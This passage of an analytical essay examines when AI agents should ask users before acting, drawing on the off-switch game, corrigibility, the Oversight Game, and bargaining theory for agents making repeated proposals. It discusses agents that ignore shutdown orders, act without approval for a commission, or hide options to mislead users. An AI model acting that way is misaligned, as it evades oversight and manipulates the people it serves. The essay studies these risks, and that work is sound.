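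*When Less Is More* (2025) found a similar effect when people compare items in pairs. With a simple counting method, answers that gave only the better item recovered the true ranking more accurately than answers that also graded how much better it was. But *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) argues that reducing finer scores to two values discards more information, so methods that use the full scores have more to gain as the scores get finer. Some early chatbot projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary signal for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

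The best kind of reply can also change during a task. Jeon and colleagues describe how an agent could choose what to ask for by weighing the expected information against the burden on the user. In their tests, demonstrations of the desired behaviour worked best at the start, when the agent knew little, and comparisons between two options worked best later. By the same reasoning, a travel agent would do well to let the user describe the trip before it proposes anything, and to ask for a yes or no only once a few packages remain.

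## Whether an agent has reason to ask before it acts

Everything so far assumes that the agent submits its proposal. Software can enforce this for actions it recognises by holding a command until the user approves it. But nobody can list every consequential action in advance, so an agent often has to decide for itself whether to ask.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision with a robot that can disable its own off switch. It examines when a robot designed purely to benefit its user would leave the switch working.

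The robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the user. It can switch itself off, which amounts to doing nothing. Or it can announce the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the off switch is a reject button, this last option is the same as submitting a proposal.

Let *U* be the action's value to the user, compared with doing nothing. The user knows *U*, but the agent knows only how likely each value is. Acting without asking yields E[*U*], the average value of *U*, and doing nothing yields 0. If the agent asks a user who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive, so asking yields E[max(*U*, 0)].

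Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Asking is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

Suppose an agent could tidy a project folder. Tidying it has a 0.7 probability of being worth 10 to the user and a 0.3 probability of deleting files the user needs, which is worth −20.

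| Agent's choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a user who judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Asking yields 6 more on average than acting, because it removes a 30% chance of losing 20. If the chance of harm were 40%, acting would lose 2 on average, so a cautious agent would do nothing. Asking would then yield 6, because the agent would carry out good actions it would otherwise have dropped.

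The argument depends on the reply being informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the user with lightning that switches the robot off at random. The robot never gains by waiting for lightning instead of choosing the better of acting and doing nothing, because a random shutdown carries no information about *U*.

The model also has only one round, and a refusal ends it. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) considered a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other 1. ("Corrigibility" means an agent's readiness to let people correct or stop it.) If the agent proposes the bad action and the user tells it to shut down, the agent learns only that this action is bad. It can expect to do more good by ignoring the order and proposing the other action in the next round. They solved this by adding a third reply, "wait". If the user chooses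 "shut down" when "wait" is available, the choice shows that no other action would be better than shutting down.

### When the user makes mistakes

Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. In the folder example, wrongly refusing a good action forfeits 10, and wrongly approving a harmful one loses 20. Weighted by how often each case arises, these mistakes reduce the value of asking by 7*e* and 6*e*, so asking yields 7 − 13*e*. Acting without asking yields 1, so asking is better only while *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%, an error rate only slightly better than the 50% of a coin toss.

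The two kinds of mistake have different consequences, though. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any belief the agent might hold and to users who are better at judging good actions than harmful ones, or the reverse. The table applies this approach to the folder example.

| User | Good actions refused | Harmful actions approved | Value of asking |
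|---|---|---|---|
| Judges correctly | 0% | 0% | 7 |
| Errs one time in ten | 10% | 10% | 5.7 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

If a user approves everything, asking neither helps nor hurts, because the outcome is the same as if the agent had acted without asking. Asking becomes worse than acting only if the user refuses enough good actions. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With a user who refused bad actions at that rate and never refused a good one, the value of asking would be 1.8, which is only 0.8 more than the value of acting, instead of 6 more.

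Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem with a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child would probably press an off switch for bad reasons, so the car shouldn't give the child one. The same reasoning is risky with adults, because it lets the agent decide which refusals count as mistakes.

### When asking has a cost

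Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut down each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwelcome, but it would take up so much attention that nobody would use it.

If an interruption lowers the user's payoff by *c*, it reduces the value of asking by the same amount. In the folder example, asking beats acting as long as 13*e* + *c* is less than 6. Asking is therefore better when *c* is below 4.7 if the user errs one time in ten (*e* = 0.1), and when *c* is below 2.1 if the user errs three times in ten.

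The agent has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain that the action is good. The next table varies the chance of harm and keeps the two values at 10 and −20. In the last column, the user errs one time in ten and each question lowers the payoff by 1.

| Chance of harm | Act | Ask, with no mistakes or cost | Ask, with mistakes and a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
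| 10% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

When the user sometimes makes mistakes and asking lowers the payoff, the agent should stop asking once the chance of harm falls below about 10.5%. This cut-off depends on how bad the harm would be. If the action had a 1% chance of destroying something worth 500, asking would be better, because acting would yield 4.9 and asking the same imperfect user would yield 7.4. An agent that reports only how confident it is therefore doesn't give a designer enough information to set a sensible rule.

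Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derived an exact limit for an agent whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The user errs as in the model of Jeon and colleagues, with fewer mistakes when β is higher or more is at stake. If interruptions cost nothing, asking is at least as good as the alternatives when

|*μ*| ≤ β*σ*²/2

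With β at 0.5, the user approves an action worth −2 about 27% of the time. If σ, the agent's uncertainty, is 4, the agent should ask whenever it expects the action to be worth between −4 and 4. Halving σ to 2 cuts this range to a quarter of its width, between −1 and 1.

Agents that would each ask when working alone may not ask when they work together. Suppose one agent books flights and another books hotels, with *σ* at 4 and β at 0.5. Each expects its booking to be worth 3, which is below the limit of 4, so each would ask if it were working alone. But if having both bookings is worth an extra 2, and the hotel agent goes ahead, the flight agent expects its own booking to add 5. That is above the limit, so it books without asking, and the hotel agent can reason the same way. Agrawal and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the combined value is the sum of the bookings' separate values.

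If asking carries any penalty, an agent with no uncertainty never asks, even when the user is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves this and reports 1,000 simulations in which a program learned someone's preferences from 30 noisy choices. A version that kept only its best estimate of those preferences never deferred to the person, while versions that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was sometimes did. The paper concludes that people who want a working off switch shouldn't penalise the agent for communicating. Removing the penalty would encourage questions, but the agent would then not take into account the burden of answering them.

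The user's error rate may rise as the agent improves, because careful review then seems less worthwhile. *Who Should Do What?* models delegation with reviewers who adjust their effort to the AI's accuracy in this way. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved that if an employer can't observe reviewers' effort and their pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payments needed to keep them trying grow without limit as the AI gets better. They propose adding audits, which can sustain a chosen level of effort at a finite cost however accurate the AI is. Users who approve their own agent's actions usually have no such scheme, so an agent that assumes a fixed error rate may overestimate how much asking helps.

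### When the agent is wrongly certain

These calculations use the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the real chance of harm in the folder example is 30%, but the agent puts it at 1%. If the interruption from a question lowers the value to the user by 1, the agent acts without asking and expects to deliver 9.7. The user gets 1 on average. Asking a user who judges correctly would have delivered an average of 6, after subtracting 1 for the interruption.

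In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that the incentive to ask in the off-switch game depends on the agent having correct beliefs, so it may disappear when the agent contains errors. Carey argued that the first version of an advanced system will probably contain errors, and that this is when people most need to be able to redirect it. He recommended studying systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, the alternative is to depend on the agent's entire set of starting beliefs or its model of what people value.

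Freedman and Gleave's post gives an example of an agent that is wrongly certain about its user's tastes. The agent is convinced that the user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the agent could explain the request away as a bias against admitting to plain tastes. More feedback won't help, because the agent has already decided how to interpret it.

A designer could make the agent less certain than the evidence justifies, so that it asks more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that, past a certain point, extra uncertainty makes the agent less useful. The loss was greater when the agent had more possible actions, because an agent that doubts its information about the user also gets worse at picking which action to propose. They concluded that designers should represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, which is harder than increasing it.

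They also noted that the user's reply is the only source of information in their model. An agent that could learn what the user wants another way might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### When the agent and the user know different things

The off-switch game assumes that the user knows what the action is worth. In practice the agent may know things that the user doesn't, such as what a script contains. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that always asking can then be a mistake, even if the agent shares the user's goals, the user reasons perfectly and asking takes no time or effort.

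In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and the user doesn't know which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
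|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because the code is worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 approves, because it is worth 2 on average. The average over all four combinations is 1. The agent can raise this to 1.75 by running version 1.0 code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asking only about version 2.0 code, which might crash the computer.

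The agent could do even better by telling the user which version the code is for. The user would then judge correctly every time, and the average would be 2. Similarly, asking is more valuable when a permission prompt explains the command instead of only showing it.

Garber and colleagues proved that an agent can always ask without loss if the user has all the agent's information. Giving the user more information, but short of everything the agent has, can make the agent ask less often under the best policy, as can allowing a limited number of messages. The average outcome never gets worse in these cases, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it serves its user.

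### The Oversight Game

During a long task, an agent must decide at each step whether to ask the user before acting, and the user must decide how closely to watch. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both decisions together. At each step, an existing agent, used without retraining, suggests an action. A control layer added to the agent chooses "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, the user chooses "trust" or "oversee".

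| | User trusts | User oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The user can keep, replace or stop it |

The user can change the action only if the agent asks and the user is paying attention. Overman and Bayati did not let the user intervene when the agent acts without asking, so that safety would depend on the agent's incentives to ask.

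The first theorem states that if an agent benefits from switching from asking to acting alone in some situation, the switch can't make the user worse off. The proof assumes that the game has a shared score, called a potential, which changes by exactly as much as either side's expected reward when that side alone changes its behaviour. It also assumes that, apart from the effect on the score, the user gains nothing from being asked more often. If the agent benefits from acting alone, the score must therefore have risen, and the user's reward rises by at least as much.

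The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the user the same reward. The theorem is then trivial, because anything that helps one helps the other equally.

The second theorem uses a common reward of this kind, which subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small penalty each time the agent asks or the user oversees. If at least one combination of behaviours never leads to an unsafe action, then the one with the smallest total penalty is stable. Neither side can reduce that total by changing only its own behaviour without making unsafe actions possible.

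Another outcome is also stable. If the user always trusts the agent, asking has a downside and changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to ask. If the agent never asks, the user gains nothing by overseeing it. The two can therefore remain stuck in a harmful pattern that neither can improve alone. Whether they end up there depends on how they learn and where they start.

Overman and Bayati first tested this on a simulated 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal by the quickest route, then placed lava across the route in three places. The simulated user could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so overseeing replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. At first, the agent asked about half of the time, and the user oversaw about half of the time. After 2,500 rounds of training, the rate of unsafe moves had fallen from about 15% to zero. By the end of training,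 the agent asked and the user oversaw at 28.2% of steps, mostly near the lava.

The second test used 144 tasks based on ToolEmu, a set of simulated scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned to play the agent and the user. After training on 114 tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones in the average run, while the simulated user oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. Before training, both already intervened at about 85% of risky steps, but also at 40% to 50% of safe ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from fewer needless interventions.

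In one task, a user asks an assistant to let party guests in through a smart lock. The assistant has an 80% chance of giving access to the wrong people and a 75% chance of leaving access open for too long. Either mistake carries a penalty of 40, and each review carries a penalty of 6, split equally between asking and overseeing.

| When the agent asks and the user oversees | Average reward |
|---|---|
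| Never | −32 |
| At every step | −18 |
| Only at the two risky steps | About 11 |

Overman and Bayati give 21 for the last strategy, but that figure appears to leave out the cost of the reviews. Including that cost does not change the ranking.

The result depends on reviews always working. Checking the guest list lowers the payoff by 6 but prevents an average loss of 32. If the user caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, as in Anthropic's experiment, a review would prevent an average loss of about 4.4, which is less than 6, so it would no longer be worthwhile. The agent would do better to leave the lock alone, but the Oversight Game, unlike the off-switch game, doesn't include the option to do nothing. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that they still need to test their approach with real people.

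### Agents with different interests

The first theorem doesn't require the agent and the user to have identical rewards, but it allows little difference between them, as a single decision shows. Suppose that letting an action go ahead, instead of having the user stop it, is worth *a* to the agent and *h* to the user.

At the start, the agent asks, and the user oversees and stops the action. If the agent switches to "play", the action goes ahead and the agent gains *a*, so the shared score must rise by *a*. Alternatively, the user first switches to "trust", which lets the action go ahead and raises the score by *h*. The agent then switches to "play" and the user switches back to "oversee", and neither change affects the outcome. Both routes end in the same place, so *a* must equal *h*. The two sides may bear different burdens from asking and overseeing, but they must have the same stake in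 the action.

A shopping agent that earns a commission of 2 on a purchase that leaves its user 5 worse off fails this test. It gains by buying without asking, and the theorem does not protect the user. An agent whose training rewarded it for winning acceptance might also fail.

Overman and Bayati also proved a weaker guarantee for agents and users who share most of their reward but each have a private part of at most κ per step. If the agent gains by acting alone, the user can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. They tested this on the lava grid by penalizing only the agent for asking and only the user for overseeing, by up to 0.5 per step. The pair still avoided the lava completely, with the agent asking at about 40% of steps and the user overseeing at about 32%. This result came from what the two sides learned and not from the guarantee,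 since with γ at 0.99 the bound on the user's loss is 200, four times the penalty for entering the lava.

The off-switch game doesn't cover the shopping agent either, because the agent in the game tries only to benefit the user. When an agent earns a commission, someone else has to enforce the approval step, for instance by making the payment system reject any charge the user hasn't confirmed.

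## Who gains when a proposal is rejected and another follows

An agent can make another proposal after the user rejects one, even if the payment system blocks every charge the user hasn't confirmed. This helps the user when the agent's only aim is to get what the user wants. For example, a user who turns down a dawn flight to Lisbon can then consider an afternoon one. When their aims differ, further proposals change the bargaining, and it isn't obvious who benefits.

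A user who expects a better offer to follow has reason to refuse one they would have accepted as a last offer, which pressures the agent to make a better first offer. But the agent also learns something about the user from a refusal, and can use it to hold out for more.

### Why an agent that can't stop has to concede

Suppose an agent sells a storage upgrade that costs nothing to supply. The upgrade is worth £100 to 60% of users and £40 to the rest, and the agent can't tell them apart. If it may make only one offer, it asks for £100 and averages £60 per user. If it asked for £40, everyone would accept, but it would average only £40.

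Now suppose the agent can keep making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal worth 5% less to both sides. If a user refuses £100, the agent should suspect that the upgrade is worth only £40 to them and lower its price. A keen user can foresee this. Waiting to pay £40 would leave them £57 better off (£60 less 5% for the delay), so they refuse any first price above £43. The agent's best plan is to ask for £43 and then £40, which brings in £41 on average. It loses almost a third of its income because it can't credibly promise to make no further offer after £100 is refused.

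If each delay reduced the value by only 1%, the first price would be £40.60. When delay matters little and every buyer values the good at more than it costs to supply, the seller ends up charging close to the lowest value any buyer might have, because it is in effect competing with its own future offers. Ronald Coase proposed this idea in 1972, and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson published a rigorous proof in 1986.

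### A low offer followed by a high one

The Coase argument relies on every buyer preferring a lower price. Users have no such shared preference about the size of a storage plan, because a plan can be too small as well as too large. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, showed that this difference can restore most of the agent's power. They extended Romer and Rosenthal's model to an agent that doesn't know the user's ideal point and can keep proposing until the user accepts.

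Their simplest example has two types of user. On the storage scale used earlier, suppose a light user's ideal point is 40, a heavy user's is 70, and the agent's is 100, with a fallback of 0. The agent knows that 75% of users are heavy, but not which type it is dealing with, and it tries to get the largest plan it can on average.

| What the agent offers | Light user ends at | Heavy user ends at | Agent's average |
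|---|---|---|---|
| Only 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Only 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| A menu of 40 and 100 | 40 | 100 | 85 |

Both types accept 80, the largest plan a light user will tolerate. When offered a menu of 40 and 100, a light user takes 40. A heavy user's ideal is 30 points from each plan, so a heavy user is just willing to take 100. If the share of heavy users is *μ*, the agent gets 40 + 60*μ* on average from the menu, which is more than 80 when *μ* is above two-thirds.

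An agent that may propose only one plan at a time can't get this result by starting high and coming down. If it opens at 100 and a user refuses, it concludes that the user is light and offers 80. A heavy user much prefers 80 to 100, so they also refuse 100 and wait for 80. Ali and colleagues showed that, as in the Coase argument, an agent whose offers only fall can't do better than 80 on average when delay matters little.

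But the agent can start low instead. Suppose each delay again reduces the value of an agreement by 5%, and the agent opens with 38. A light user accepts, because 38 is only 2 points from their ideal and a refusal would lead to offers of 100, which are worse for them than the fallback. A heavy user refuses, because waiting is just as good. Accepting 38 gains them 38 points over the fallback, and accepting 100 later gains them 40, which the delay reduces to 38. Since only heavy users refuse, the agent then offers 100 and has no reason to go lower.

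Ali and colleagues call this "leapfrogging". As delay becomes less important, the opening offer approaches 40 and the agent's average approaches 85, the same as with the menu. The light user gets what they want, but the heavy user ends up 30 points from their ideal instead of 10, because refusing the opening offer shows the agent that they are a heavy user.

Leapfrogging can't work on price alone, because every buyer would accept the low opening price. But Ali and colleagues cite a model by Board and Pycia in which something similar happens because buyers with little interest in the good leave at once for another option. The seller knows that anyone who stays is keen, so it can keep its price high.

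The agent's best opening depends on the share of heavy users. If the share is below two-thirds, the agent starts somewhat above 80 and comes down. If it is between two-thirds and about 81%, the agent leapfrogs immediately. If it is higher, the agent first proposes 100, which a heavy user accepts with some probability. After a refusal, the agent chooses at random between leapfrogging and coming down gradually. The randomness matters because a heavy user who was sure of a quick offer of 80 would always refuse 100.

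### Several stable outcomes

Ali and colleagues then allowed the user's ideal point to lie anywhere in a range. They assumed that the user's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, and that the agent's best one-off menu would run from some cut-off up to its own ideal. Their main theorem states that if delay matters little, there is an equilibrium in which the agent does almost as well as it could by committing to a whole sequence of proposals in advance. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour.)

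No sequence of proposals can get the agent a better outcome than the best arrangement offered once. Suppose an agreement on 80 comes so late that it has lost a third of its value. Both sides would be equally happy with a two-thirds chance of 80 now and the fallback otherwise. Any use of delay is therefore equivalent to a menu of such lotteries offered once at the start.

The agent can reach this limit by first proposing no change, which users with low ideal points accept. It then offers 100 and lowers the offer in small steps until it reaches the cut-off. It can stop there because the users who would have waited for a lower offer have already accepted the first proposal.

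Another equilibrium may exist in which the agent starts with a high proposal and keeps conceding until nearly every user gets their ideal point. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the two sides expect of each other, and Ali and colleagues call these expectations norms. If users believe that the agent will always concede eventually, they reject high proposals, which forces the agent to concede.

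The next table shows how much this matters for three groups of users. In each group, ideal points run from 0 to 100. The most common ideal point is three times as likely as the least common, and likelihood changes linearly between them. The figures are the agent's average when delay has almost no downside.

| Most common ideal point | Best single offer | Repeated offers, worst equilibrium for the agent | Repeated offers, best equilibrium for the agent |
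|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| 50 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |

When most users want little change, repeated offers help the agent and also bring each user close to their ideal. When most want large plans, the agent prefers to make one offer of 100 and stop. Being able to make further offers can only hurt it, because users may refuse 100 in the hope of a smaller offer.

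In the middle case, the ability to propose again may help or hurt the agent, and users have far more at stake than it does. If the agent concedes fully, nearly every user gets their ideal plan. In the agent's best equilibrium, the cut-off is about 77. Roughly a third of users keep their present allowance, half move to 77, and the average user ends up 18 points from their ideal. The agent gains only 2.5 points from this. The best single offer, a plan of 87, would be even worse for users, leaving them 23 points from their ideal on average.

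An agent that can offer a full menu each round may not depend on expectations in this way. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) models a broker that sells data to producers over many rounds. A wide range of outcomes is possible with simple contracts, even when everyone is patient. But if the broker can offer a full menu of qualities and prices, it immediately gets as much as it would if it could commit to its future offers.

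### Experiments with people

Early laboratory tests did not support the Coase argument. In a 1995 experiment by Rapoport, Erev and Zwick, sellers opened with higher prices when delay mattered less, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Reynolds found in 2000 that opening prices rose when sellers had more rounds to make offers.

In *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, Fanning and Kloosterman (2017) suspected that concerns about fairness had distorted these results. A seller who resents giving a keen buyer a bargain may refuse to lower the price, and a seller who cares only about money can profit by imitating such a seller. So they designed a test in which the only thing hidden from the proposer was how much the other person cared about fairness.

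In one experiment, 236 students bargained in pairs over how to divide 100 chips. One student proposed a split, and the other set the smallest number of chips they would accept. In some sessions the game ended after one offer, and in others it continued until the pair agreed, with the chips losing 5% of their value each round. The proposer learned only whether the offer had succeeded, as an AI agent does when a user rejects its proposal without giving a reason.

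The clearest test came when each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so splitting the money equally meant giving away 75 chips. The table shows averages for the last five of each student's ten games. One unit of payoff is the value of one chip to the responder.

| | One offer | Offers until agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first offer | 55 | 70 |
| Fewest chips the responder would take at first | 36 | 72 |
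| Responder's payoff | 47 | 71 |
| Proposer's payoff | 100 | 72 |

Responders doubled their demands when they knew that another offer could follow. Many were evidently holding out for a better offer. Some may have insisted on equality out of principle, but that alone can't explain the difference between the two versions of the game. Holding out was worthwhile on average, since proposers whose first offer failed raised the next one by about 8%, more than the 5% lost to the delay. At least 70% of pairs agreed within two rounds.

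Proposers had to learn this. They opened at 47 chips on average in their first game with repeated offers, and at 71 by their tenth. A person negotiating with a software agent may have had less practice than the agent.

The experiment strongly supports the view that further offers favour the person who can refuse. But leapfrogging was impossible in it, because everyone wants more chips. Ali and colleagues suggested laboratory experiments to find out which equilibrium people settle on when they prefer an ideal amount to either more or less, as they do with storage plans.

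Evidence from real sales is less direct, because both sides usually make offers. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million negotiations on eBay. Sellers' offers fell and buyers' offers rose as the bargaining went on. More patient buyers paid less, and experienced traders on either side got better deals.

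### Negotiations between language models

Language models also bargain for longer than theory predicts, and for somewhat different reasons than the theory gives. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. One model sold goods to another, which knew whether demand was high or low. For up to ten rounds, the two took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Ideal bargainers would have settled in 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98.

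A buyer with high demand can gain by behaving like one with low demand, much as a keen user gains by refusing £100. Liang and Xu had the buyers' reasoning classified turn by turn. High-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand buyers in about 14% of their turns, compared with 1% for buyers who really did have low demand. So the models sometimes refuse strategically, but they pretended least often when the buyer was impatient, which is when the theory predicts they should pretend most often.

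The split depended most on the level of patience set in each model's prompt, which accounted for 90% of the differences in the buyer's share that the experiment's design could explain. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer got 40% of the gains, compared with about 13% in theory. When the seller was the impatient one, the buyer got 71%, compared with 91% in theory. The more patient side got the larger share in both cases, as theory predicts, but the splits were closer to even.

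The more persistent seller also made more profit. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it held out for 2.46 rounds on average and made $931. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it settled after 2.03 rounds and made $680. These models are no longer the strongest available, and current ones may bargain differently.

When bargaining is repeated, responders can also come to accept worse offers. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) includes a ten-round game between 300 pairs of language-model agents simulating people. In each pair, one agent proposed a split and the other accepted or refused. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Refusals rose to 19% in the seventh round, then dropped to about 2% even though the offers had become much worse. Unlike in Fanning and Kloosterman's game, an acceptance didn't end the bargaining,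 so proposers could respond to it by offering less in the next round.

An agent can exploit a refusal, or respond well to it, only if it can predict what the person will do next. Models trained to be helpful assistants may be poorly suited to this. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used pairs of models to predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, including whether to accept offers from a language model. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to give answers that people approve of.

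The base model predicted people's behaviour better than the version with further training in 213 of 235 comparisons, but the further-trained version did better in the first round. Shapira and colleagues suggest that further training teaches models how people ought to behave, which predicts behaviour well until the players have a history with each other. After that, people also retaliate and return favours. The test used only the probability that a model gave to each possible answer, so an agent that reasons at length about its user might do better.

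### What changes when the proposer is software

The theory assumes that users look ahead. If they instead accept anything better than the fallback, the agent can start at 100 and lower its offer after each rejection. A heavy user accepts 100 immediately, and a light user refuses until the offer reaches 80. The agent averages 95, as much as if it had known each user's type.

The same method works for any ideal point. A user whose ideal is 30 would refuse every plan from 100 down to 61 and accept 60, which is no better for them than the fallback. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer needs to know the user's preferences to get this result, but an agent that can make 41 proposals without penalty can get it without that knowledge. In practice, few users would consider 41 proposals, but an agent that lowered its offer by ten points at a time would need only five.

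A threshold rule also protects the user when the agent can make repeated proposals. If this user accepts nothing above 40, the agent ends up at 40 however many proposals it makes. The same holds in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model of delegated search. An agent that doesn't know the threshold can propose its options in its own order of preference until the user accepts one, which is the option it would have proposed first if it had known the threshold. Repeated proposals therefore don't change the outcome for a user who keeps to the rule, but they do give the user more chances to break it or to approve something by mistake.

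Ali and colleagues assume that delay hurts both sides equally. With a software agent, it mostly burdens the user, who has to read each proposal while the agent generates the next one in seconds. Suppose a light user knows that refusing 80 will lead to four more unacceptable offers, and finds each one as unwelcome as a plan 5 points further from their ideal. The repeated requests make refusing 20 points worse, even though they don't change the user's storage, so the user will accept anything up to 100.

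A user can avoid this burden by having their own agent answer the proposals. Liang and Xu point out that the agent's patience is a setting, separate from how much a delay matters to the user. The user can therefore tell it to bargain as if delay didn't matter. In their experiment, however, each model had access to the other's patience setting, so the results don't show what happens when both sides keep their settings secret.

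A developer might also be able to make the promise that Coase's seller can't, by programming an agent to make one offer and stop, or to follow a fixed schedule. In the example with light and heavy users, the agent could offer 100 and wait to offer 80 until delay had reduced the value by a third. A heavy user would then accept 100 immediately, and the agent would average about 88 instead of 85. This works only if users believe the agent will follow the schedule, and they usually can't inspect the code.

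Limiting a biased agent to one proposal protects users who would tire of repeated requests or who judge each offer only against the fallback. But it also removes the pressure on the proposer to concede, which helped responders in Fanning and Kloosterman's experiment. A limit works better with a good fallback or a way for users to say what they want.

A user's answer matters more if the agent remembers it, because it can affect later offers. If a heavy user accepted 100, the agent can open there at the next renewal, when 100 may also have become the fallback. The user then has a reason to refuse an offer they like, to avoid revealing how much they would accept. Ali and colleagues leave this case for future work. An agent that forgets everything between tasks can't exploit earlier answers this way, but even one acting in the user's interest will keep proposing dawn flights to someone who has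 refused them before.

### Learning what to accept over many tasks

Users can also learn from repetition. The threshold rule works best when the user knows roughly what the agent can find, but a new user lacks this knowledge. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) studies a user who starts without it but delegates the same kind of task many times. Before each task, the user announces which proposals they will accept. The user aims to keep their total shortfall small compared with the best fixed rule, which they could have chosen only with hindsight.

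Suppose the agent always has the same three options, worth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 to the user, and prefers them in the reverse order. The user can raise the threshold after each success:

| Task | What the user accepts | What the agent proposes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | More than 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | More than 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | More than 0.9 | Nothing | 0.9 |
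| 5 onwards | At least 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The total shortfall is 1.9, whether the user delegates ten tasks or ten thousand. If the agent has a great many options, raising the threshold one step at a time takes too long. A faster method keeps the total shortfall on the order of log log *T*, where *T* is the number of tasks, which grows only from about 1.5 for a hundred tasks to 2.6 for a million.

Usually the options change from one task to the next, as fares and hotels do. The user then has to try different thresholds to see which does best on average. Under some further assumptions, the total shortfall over *T* tasks is at most of the order of √(*T* log *T*). By that measure, the average shortfall per task shrinks about sevenfold between the hundredth task and the ten-thousandth, which is slow learning for someone who books a few trips a year.

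All this assumes that the agent treats each task separately. An agent that plans ahead can disrupt the user's learning by hiding its best option. In the example, it could propose nothing in the third task. The user would wrongly conclude that 0.5 was the most the agent could offer and go back to accepting it. The agent would lose a little in that task but get an option it prefers in every later one, and the user would lose 0.4 each time. Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed that if the agent cares about distant tasks as much as the present one, no method can guarantee that the user's average shortfall will shrink towards zero.

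If the agent cares less about later tasks, the user can wait a set number of tasks before acting on what they learn, so that the reward for hiding an option comes too late to be worth it. For example, if the agent gives each task 90% of the weight of the one before, the user should wait 47 tasks to ensure that the agent never sacrifices more than 0.1 on a task to mislead them. With one booking a week, the user would wait most of a year before each change of threshold.

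The method also works only if the agent gains something worthwhile from the options the user likes. If it gains almost nothing from them, it loses little by hiding them, so even a long wait may not deter it.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues note that their results for an agent that doesn't plan ahead also apply to a series of different agents that have the same options and each deal with the user once. A software agent that starts every task afresh and has no stake in later ones fits that description. A provider that uses records of what users accepted to adjust its agent over the years is closer to the patient agent that the user can't outwait.

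## What an agent learns when acceptance is the reward

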